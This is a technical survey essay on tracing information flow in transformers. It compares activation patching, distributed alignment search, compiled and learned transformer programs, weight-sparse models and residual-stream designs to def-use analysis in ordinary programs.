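When angr reports a false link through memory, no value passes from the write to the read. The link from "IN" to "utions" does carry a value, because "IN" adds to the score of "utions" every time it appears. It is more like a useless instruction in a program than one of angr's false links. A compiler can delete useless instructions, but nobody can delete just one virtual weight by editing the transformer's parameters, because each parameter affects many virtual weights.

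An analyst therefore needs evidence besides size to decide which links to keep. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) uses size only to choose candidates. Its method, WeightLens, selects links that are far larger than the rest and uses them to predict which tokens activate a transcoder feature. It then runs the model on each token and discards the predictions that fail. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The descriptions were about as good as those from methods that examine large amounts of text. However, the test favours features that respond to particular tokens and gives little information about those that depend on context.

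Whether a link is useful also depends on the input text. "Harmful" means harmful on average over the training data, and two features that never occur together there could occur together in an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think analysts can probably ignore these weights when studying a model's intended behaviour, but say the idea needs serious scrutiny. An analyst looking for ways to break the model would want to include them.

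### Looking for better units

Turner and colleagues suspect that the model still looks dense because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose each of 1,000 upper-case tokens should raise the score of all the others. Linking every pair of tokens directly takes about a million links, but linking each token to and from one intermediate variable for "upper case" takes 2,000. A phi function saves links in the same way when many definitions reach many uses. Languages or parts of speech might serve as intermediate variables in a transformer, though Turner and colleagues have not yet found such a set of units.

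Another approach is to train the units to have few links. In *Sparsely-Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) learned which virtual weights to switch off while training transcoders and autoencoders on Pythia-70m. In one run, features had a median of about 100 links each. Many of the features and links made sense, but Drori doubted that they revealed much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders. Many features never became active, and some concepts split into pieces, so a later feature might need separate links from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" features instead of one link from an "animal" feature. One can also train the transformer itself with mostly zero weights, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

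Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* explores parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into components instead of its activations into features. Advocates of the method expect it to avoid dividing one concept into many features. Turner and colleagues point out that these components would still communicate through the residual stream, so their virtual weights should show similar interference.

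It is also uncertain how far these numbers apply to larger models. The small model's loss was still falling when training stopped, some of its transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the measurements leave out the transcoder's error. The model has only one MLP layer, so it has no links from one transcoder feature to another, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues examined and the closest match to def-use links between a program's internal variables. The "utions" example proves that a trained transformer can contain a large and purely harmful link, but the share of such links in a deep model could be quite different. Turner and colleagues expect their measures to require too much computation for most links in the largest models, so analysts would have to use substitutes such as ERA and TWERA there.

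## Directions that are written but not read, and read but not written

Ordinary programs contain two kinds of broken chain. A dead store sets a location that no later instruction reads, and liveness analysis finds it. An uninitialised read uses a location that nothing has set, so no definition reaches it. This short program, which receives a number x in edx and returns its result in esi, has one of each:

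```
(1) mov eax, edx           ; copy x to eax, which nothing reads
(2) mov ecx, edx           ; copy x to ecx
(3) lea esi, [ecx+ebx*2]   ; esi = ecx + 2*ebx, but nothing has set ebx
```

If ebx happens to hold zero, the program returns x, which travels from line 2 to line 3. Suppose an analyst runs it with x = 1, pauses before line 3, and changes eax to 3 and ebx to 2. The program now returns 5. This doesn't show that line 1 supplies line 3, because the analyst set ebx by hand. A common experiment on transformers can make the same change in one step, but there the result looks like evidence of a link.

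### Patching along a direction

Activation patching runs a model on a source input and saves one of its activations. It then runs the model on a base input, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If patching one component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer.

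To look for features inside a component, researchers replace only part of the activation. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its base value.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a tiny network that does the same sum as the program above. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, different patches give these results:

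| Patched direction | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The base state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 1/√2, and the source state's is 5/√2. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The output rises to 5, just as it would if x had changed, although the output never reads h₁ and no input changes h₂.

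Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if setting the activation along it to any value leaves the output unchanged, as with h₁. They call a direction dormant if swapping its values between real inputs barely changes the output, though some other value would change it, as with h₂. A patch along an equal mixture of the two measures a difference in the disconnected part and writes half of it into the dormant part. Unequal mixtures have a weaker effect.

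In this network, patching along a unit direction v changes the output by (v·Δ)(v·r), where Δ = (4, 0, 4) is the difference between the two hidden states and r = (0, 2, 1) contains the output weights. The effects along h₃, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are +4, +4 and −4, which add up to the effect of patching the whole state. On real inputs the last two effects always cancel, but a patch along only one of those directions leaves its effect uncancelled.

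### Distributed alignment search

Researchers rarely choose v by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns v from examples. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, with a variable such as which of two names came first. For each pair of inputs, the causal model gives the answer that should result if only that variable took its value from the source input. Gradient descent then adjusts v until patched runs produce that answer, while the network's weights stay fixed.

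For a variable that needs k dimensions, DAS learns k perpendicular directions, as the benchmark *MIB* (2025) describes. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to use. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the answer the causal model predicts. In the tiny network, h₃ and (1, 1, 0)/√2 would both score 100%.

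### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in the indirect object task. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the inhibition heads, which signal the order of the names, and the name movers, which read that signal. Earlier experiments, however, had found that this MLP contributed little. Its output weights map 3,072 neuron activations to 768 stream dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are causally disconnected.

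They used DAS to learn one direction in these activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

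| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

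Patching the learned MLP direction removes nearly half of the preference, while patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens it. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, but the stream direction does not. The stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

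The most convincing experiment used an MLP layer with random weights. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on this layer's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in output to the real layer's output. This removed even more of the preference than the original MLP direction did. A random layer can't have learned anything about names, so the effect seems to depend on the layer's position between the writers and readers of the signal. The problem remained when they used 100 dimensions instead of one. That patch removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% after they separated the disconnected and readable parts.

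### Facts that a layer may not store

The second experiment used GPT2-XL, a larger model, and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in an MLP layer, aiming to make the model give one landmark's location for the other when they patched along it. This often worked, but patching only the readable part of the direction, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no such effect.

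Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, which changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP layer's output weights. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention gave the new answer less than 0.1% of the possible gain in probability. A successful edit may therefore use a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

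To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues propose patching only the readable part of a direction and comparing how much real inputs vary along the readable and unreadable parts. They also recommend patching the whole component, checking which components write to the direction, and preferring the residual stream to MLP activations. Every update to a token passes through that token's residual stream, and they found no direction after layer 8 that goes unread by all later components.

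### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". An activation varies across inputs along some directions, and changes along others have no effect on the next layer. There is no reason for these two sets of directions to be perpendicular, so a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part.

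Wu and colleagues use the example of h₃ in the tiny network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output does not read, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which it does. They calculate that patching only the readable part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test too.

This result depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of 0.45. Scaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, with or without the scaling. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP layer, which has 768 outputs.

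Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. A direction that switches 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, looks to them like a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve a tiny preference without changing the model's behaviour. In these prompts, however, the average log odds were 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log odds leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1.

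Their own replication also suggests that accuracy is a poor measure for single components. Its results were similar to the original ones for the stream (70%) and the MLP layer (4%). But directions learned in individual layer-8 heads all scored 0%, including those in head 8.6, which other experiments had linked to the name movers. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored below 20%.

Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how DAS behaves when trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

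The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about what a patch should explain. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure, since the network does respond this way when someone sets its activations. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the network uses on its own inputs. They concede that their MLP layer could contain two real signals that cancel, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between a writer and a reader would contain such a pair.

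The answer also depends on the units of analysis. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the tiny network's hidden coordinates lets (1, 1, 0)/√2 take over the role of h₃, and nothing within the hidden layer marks either one as the true route. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's activations with the stream that bypasses it. An analyst looking for a def-use link can't mix components freely, because the link connects particular ones. Here the link would run from this MLP layer to the name movers, and on ordinary prompts the layer seems to supply them very little.

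### When learned subspaces can be trusted

More flexible searches make high accuracy less informative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear map in DAS with non-linear ones and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object task even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result but doesn't rule out the (1, 1, 0)/√2 example, which is already linear.

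Another approach is to choose subspaces without rewarding their effect on the output. Huang and Hahn do this by looking for subspaces that carry little information about each other, and they argue that this protects their method from misleading subspaces. The split behind (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces two parts that both vary with x and so carry a lot of information about each other, which should make the method less likely to choose it. Huang and Hahn did not test this directly. They also patched only in the residual stream and inspected the subspaces they found.

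A patch can also put the network into a state that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in a network whose states all have the form (x, 0, x). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produce such states. They consider the divergence harmless for many purposes if later layers don't read it, but it may also activate a hidden pathway. In one of their constructed examples, a patch changes the predicted class entirely through a neuron that is inactive on every real input.

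To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps patched states close to the average of real states with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to real ones without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, directions trained with a version of this penalty also transferred better to new classes. Keeping patched states closer to real ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

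*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more direct check by comparing a learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch needs no training and copies everything the network computed there. In the tiny network, DAS could push the output past 5. If training rewards larger effects, the best direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between Δ and r, and patching along it gives 9.3.

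They tested this in six models with up to about a billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS with its usual training objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output even though the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch at one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

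Much of the extra effect came from the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each place, its results came close. Training it to match the effect of changing the whole input still produced too large an effect, because a single place normally carries only part of the input's effect. At the 4,300 places, holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of the summed effect of DAS, so many of these patches seem to change where later heads attend.

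Their comparison measures only the size of an effect, so a wrong direction can pass. In the tiny network, for example, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2 small, the stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust removes 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, so part of its effect is probably excess even if it points roughly the right way. Patching the whole state can also miss real signals that cancel each other out.

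### Testing a single link

To show that a later component uses what an earlier one wrote along a direction, an analyst needs three pieces of evidence.

First, the writer's output must vary along the direction on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues checked this for their stream direction by taking its dot product with the output of every head and MLP layer. Among the heads, only the inhibition heads had dot products that changed with the order of the names. The layer-8 MLP's output differed only weakly between the two orders along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention, until the patch changed that output.

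Second, the reader must respond to the direction within the range of values that real inputs produce. Working in the residual stream doesn't guarantee this for an individual link. Each direction may have some later component that reads it, but each name mover's query reads only 64 dimensions. The other dimensions are causally disconnected from that query, and a learned direction can combine them with a dormant direction among the 64.

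Third, blocking only that path must change what the reader computes. Path patching can test this if the analyst replaces only the writer's contribution along the direction, using its value from a second prompt where the feature has a different value, and keeps the normalisation scale fixed.

The tiny network shows why the third test has to use what a component wrote. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes the first two tests, because the hidden state varies along it and the output responds to it. Deleting the direction from the hidden state also seems to confirm the link, since with x = 5 the state becomes (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls from 5 to 0. But if h₁, h₂ and h₃ come from three separate components, removing the write to h₁ leaves the output at 5, while removing the write to h₃ reduces it to 0.

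For an attention head, the analyst should measure the change in its attention scores before softmax as well as the change in the model's answer. Later components may compensate for the missing write, and removing one inhibition head may hardly change where a name mover attends if other inhibition heads already push its attention close to its limit. Each write to the query still contributes separately to the scores before softmax.

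## Transformers built with separate storage for each value

An ordinary transformer is hard to trace largely because every component adds its output to a vector that already holds other outputs. The simplest alternative is to append each output to the end of the vector. The stream then grows from x₀ to (x₀, o₁), then to (x₀, o₁, o₂) and so on, and every value keeps its own address, as in SSA form. A later component reads

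W₀x₀ + W₁o₁ + … + Wₙoₙ

with a separate block of weights for each earlier output. The ordinary stream is the special case in which all the blocks are the same matrix, W_in. With separate blocks, training can set one of them to zero without changing the others, so a component can ignore one write and still read the rest.

Storing each value separately would make the residual stream much wider. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads each produce 64 numbers, and 36,864 MLP neurons each produce one. Appending these to the 768-dimensional embedding gives 768 + 144 × 64 + 36,864 = 46,848 numbers per token, 61 times the present width. A neuron in the last layer would need 43,776 input weights instead of 768.

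A short list of links requires both separate addresses and components that read only a few of them. If no block of weights is zero, every later component still reads the output of every earlier one, even with separate addresses. Researchers have built small models that meet both requirements.

### Programs compiled into weights

One way to build such a model is to write the program first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. RASP's operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each token from values at the same token, as an MLP layer does. A select operation marks the pairs of tokens that meet a condition, and an aggregate operation averages a value over the marked tokens. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does.

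One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first defines a variable is_x, then averages it over the current and earlier tokens to get frac_prevs:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr builds a graph of the operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately into an MLP layer or an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Every variable gets its own subspace, which is perpendicular to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network. The stream for this program has 14 dimensions, 12 for the inputs and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. Apart from the inputs that set the attention pattern, the def-use list has two links, from the token to is_x and from is_x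 to frac_prevs. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, so the size of one variable doesn't affect how the others are scaled.

Lindner and colleagues then compressed such a program into a smaller stream. They made every component write through one matrix W and read through its transpose. They trained only W, aiming to match both the final output and the output of each layer. With six dimensions, the example program worked about as well as it had with 14.

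With eight dimensions, W mostly gave separate dimensions to the values the program needs (is_x, frac_prevs and the input for "x"). It dropped the inputs for the other letters. The position inputs, only one of which is active at a time, had overlapping directions, as mutually exclusive features do in other toy models. The directions for is_x and the "x" input also overlapped, presumably because they carry almost the same information.

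Compression changed a sorting program more. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiler had given every possible position its own dimension, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number along one direction. The links in the source program may still be right, but the compiler's labels no longer describe the data passed along them.

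*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a later collection of 86 compiled programs that avoids this kind of compression. The collection's creators instead trained a transformer to respond to interventions the way the compiled one does, which they expect to give more realistic weights.

Recovering a program from compiled weights is not trivial, even when the weights are uncompressed. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP programs from the weights Tracr produces. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. For def-use analysis, the exact-match rate matters more, because two programs can compute the same function through different variables.

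### Programs learned from data

Nobody can write a language model by hand in RASP. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, therefore trained transformers under restrictions that guarantee a translation into code afterwards. Their models append outputs instead of adding them. In the basic version, each variable takes one of k values and occupies k dimensions, exactly one of which is 1. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each head appends another. With L layers of H heads, the final width is

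(2 + L × H) × k

One small model had two layers with one head each and k = 10, so its residual stream grew to (2 + 2) × 10 = 40 dimensions.

Reading is just as restricted, since each head selects exactly one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies from the nearest token that matches. If no token matches, it copies from the first token. During training, each of these choices is a probability distribution that gradually narrows to one option. A fixed procedure then converts the model into a Python program that gives identical outputs.

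The small model's task was to continue sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is 1, the number that followed the earlier "a". It learned to do this perfectly. Its program amounts to two lines:

```
prev   = token at (position - 1)
answer = nearest token whose prev equals the current token
```

This is an induction head. A variable name in the code shows that the second head's keys depend on the first head's output. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, researchers needed composition scores and eigenvalues to show this dependence.

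For harder tasks, Friedman and colleagues added heads that count matching tokens and MLPs that act as lookup tables with two input variables. Sequences were at most 8 tokens long, or 16 for the bracket tasks.

| Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0 |
| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often | 98.40 |
| Sort a sequence | 99.83 |
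| List tokens by frequency | 75.69 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 |

The best sorting model has three layers, each with eight heads and four MLPs. Each head makes three reads and each MLP makes two, which gives 96 reads in all. A standard transformer with the same heads would have 576 links between heads alone.

A program can have a short list of links and still be complicated. A smaller sorting model, with two layers of four heads each, became about 300 lines of Python. One head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions, which helps on short sequences but is not a general way to sort. A hand-written RASP program can sort with only two layers and one head. As *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) explains, the final classifier still adds up weighted contributions from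 the variables for each possible answer, and the 300 lines leave out its weights.

The approach has not scaled well. Accuracy fell on longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting these models were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because programs that obey the same restrictions could solve many of the tasks perfectly. On one practical task, finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, their model did better than a standard transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. But this test used sentences of at most 32 words.

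### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A less restrictive approach keeps the shared stream and limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

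If about one in 1,000 of a neuron's weights is nonzero, the neuron would read about two coordinates of a 2,000-coordinate stream and write to about two. If the choices were random, only about one pair of neurons in 500 would have a nonzero virtual weight between them. The zeros also depend on the particular coordinates used. An analyst can rotate an ordinary transformer's stream without changing the output, but here a rotation would make most of the zeros nonzero. Several components can still add to the same coordinate, so a coordinate is not a variable with a single definition.

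Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. A circuit is a set of neurons, attention channels and individual reads and writes, joined by nonzero weights. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

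The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 links. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The four main parts of this circuit have 41 links to the whole network, and the task uses nine of them. An analyst could plausibly check all 41 without knowing the task in advance.

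Other circuits are less isolated. One that counts how deeply lists are nested uses six channels with 283 links to the rest of the model, and simplifying it by hand removed further parts with another 1,217 links. The circuit still led to a correct prediction about how the model fails. It measures depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

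The sparse models that provide this readability need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other uses.

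A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studied single weights rather than circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and some of them did on the third. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then checked whether they described what the complete models do, and found four problems.

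First, the search could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. In the normal version, the model reads a sentence about a named person and predicts "he" or "she". Drori changed the required answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on the altered task, compared with about 10 for similar performance on the real one.

Second, a circuit could leave out an important step. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the person's name. The circuit contained no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended to all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because the value nodes the search kept respond almost only to names.

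Third, some nodes changed their function. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

The fourth problem is the most serious for anyone who wants to predict behaviour. In a simplified version of the indirect object task, the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori ran the search 100 times, using only prompts where the two people had different genders. On these prompts, a shortcut also gives the right answer: choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many found only the shortcut and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

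Part of the trouble is that removing most of a network, like patching a dormant direction, puts the rest in a state that no input produces. A search that rewards only the right answer will exploit this. For example, removing nodes shortens the stream vector, so the final normalisation magnifies what is left. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its original values, circuits with the same loss became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

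Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results are therefore evidence against this way of choosing circuits, not against sparse weights. The complete list of nonzero weights is still exact, but it is uncertain which of them matter for a task.

### Transcoders with few connections

*Sparsely-Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* switches off most of the virtual weights between the features that describe an existing model, which training a sparse model from scratch doesn't explain. The same weights are off for every input, and they contribute exactly zero, so an analyst doesn't have to choose a cut-off for which links to ignore.

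During training, Drori ran one version in which the features read the original model's activations, and a sparse version in which each feature received only the contributions from earlier features linked to it. The sparse version tested whether those few links were enough. A further penalty kept the two versions close, so that the sparse version would not solve the task in a different way.

The resulting list is incomplete. It takes attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, so it can't show why a head attends where it does. Every feature also keeps an unrestricted link to the stream at the start of the first layer. Even with every switch on, errors build up from layer to layer because each set of features reads the approximate output of earlier sets. The switches take a lot of memory, since doubling the number of features quadruples the number of possible links.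 Drori expects clear gains in readability only below about 20 links per feature, a fifth of the median in the run described earlier.

### Several streams side by side

Some developers have changed the residual stream to improve performance, with no aim of making it readable. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with n parallel ones, often four, each as wide as the original. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update as

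x′ = H_res x + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x)

where x has one row per stream and F is an attention or MLP layer. H_pre blends the streams into a single input for the layer, H_post determines how much of the output goes into each stream, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. Each of these has a fixed part and a part that depends on the current contents of the streams.

These matrices mix whole streams, not the dimensions within them. Before normalisation, the link from layer k to layer l is therefore the usual virtual weight multiplied by a single number:

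c = H_pre,l · H_res,l−1 ⋯ H_res,k+1 · H_post,kᵀ

In an ordinary transformer, c is always 1. Here it changes with the input, so an analyst can't rank the links from the weights alone. But c is the same for every head or neuron in a given pair of layers, and the analyst can record it during a run. A value near zero removes all the direct links between those layers.

Unrestricted hyper-connections can even perform a real kill. If a row of H_res is all zeros, it erases whatever the corresponding stream held. The same freedom makes training unstable, because the mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues found that the product could amplify a signal by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after around 12,000 training steps.

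Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of H_res to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Suppose a layer writes 3 into the first of two streams, and each later layer keeps 90% of each stream in place and moves 10% to the other:

| Layers later | Stream 1 | Stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 0.54 |
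| 10 | 1.66 | 1.34 |

The total stays at 3, so mixing can no longer delete a write, only obscure which stream it went into. With four streams, the method adds 6.7% to training time.

Links are harder to list than in an ordinary transformer, and H_res, the matrix that complicates them most, is also the most useful. In a preliminary test of unrestricted hyper-connections, the three matrices together lowered the loss by 0.027, and H_res alone accounted for 0.022 of this. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the DeepSeek-V4 models use mHC, so anyone tracing links in them has to account for these matrices.

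### Layers that select among earlier outputs

Another recent design comes closer to the appended stream. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, store the outputs of earlier layers separately and let each layer choose how much of each to read. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

aₗ = αₗ₀x₀ + αₗ₁o₁ + … + αₗ,ₗ₋₁oₗ₋₁

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. The layer computes them by normalising the length of each stored output, taking its dot product with a learned query vector, and applying softmax to the results. The query is fixed after training, but the outputs vary from token to token, so the weights do too.

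If A and B from the earlier example are in different layers and write (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), a component that reads along the first coordinate of an ordinary stream receives 3 from A and 1.2 from B. If the reader's layer instead gives A a weight of 0.85, B a weight of 0.1 and the empty starting vector a weight of 0.05, the reader receives 2.55 from A and 0.12 from B. A's contribution is now about 21 times as large as B's, up from 2.5 times. No component has to write a negative copy of B's output to achieve this, and a later layer can still read B at full strength.

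Separate storage makes links easier to list for a particular run, because the weights show how much each layer takes from each earlier one. If GPT-2 small used this design, with attention and MLP layers counted separately, it would have 24 layers and 300 weights per token. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the list would rank all the links instead of narrowing them to a set of definitions. Each stored MLP output would still combine 3,072 neurons in 768 dimensions, so features written by the same layer could still overlap. All the heads in a layer would share the same weights. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) relaxes this sharing by making several independent selections per layer, which gives each link several weights.

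Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models group the layers. In Block Attention Residuals, outputs within a block add up as in an ordinary stream, and later layers attend to the block totals. With blocks of eight layers, layer 24 would attend to only four vectors: the embedding, the totals of layers 1–8 and 9–16, and the running total of layers 17–23. An analyst could see how much layer 24 reads from layers 1–8 together, but would need virtual weights to separate each layer's contribution.

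*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of this size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the design in a 48-billion-parameter model, where it improved results on every task they evaluated. Kimi (2026) has since used Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

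It is less clear how selective the layers become. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the largest weight in deeper layers was about 0.2, so at least five sources contribute to each read. They attribute this to layers selecting from running totals, which resemble one another because each contains everything written before it. Their version selects from the changes that individual layers make, and it lowered perplexity by 1.7% to 8.2% in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. But *Depth Memory* describes the original full design as already storing individual outputs, so the 0.2 figure may not apply to it. An analyst would have to check which version a model uses, because a running total combines the values that separate storage was meant to keep apart.
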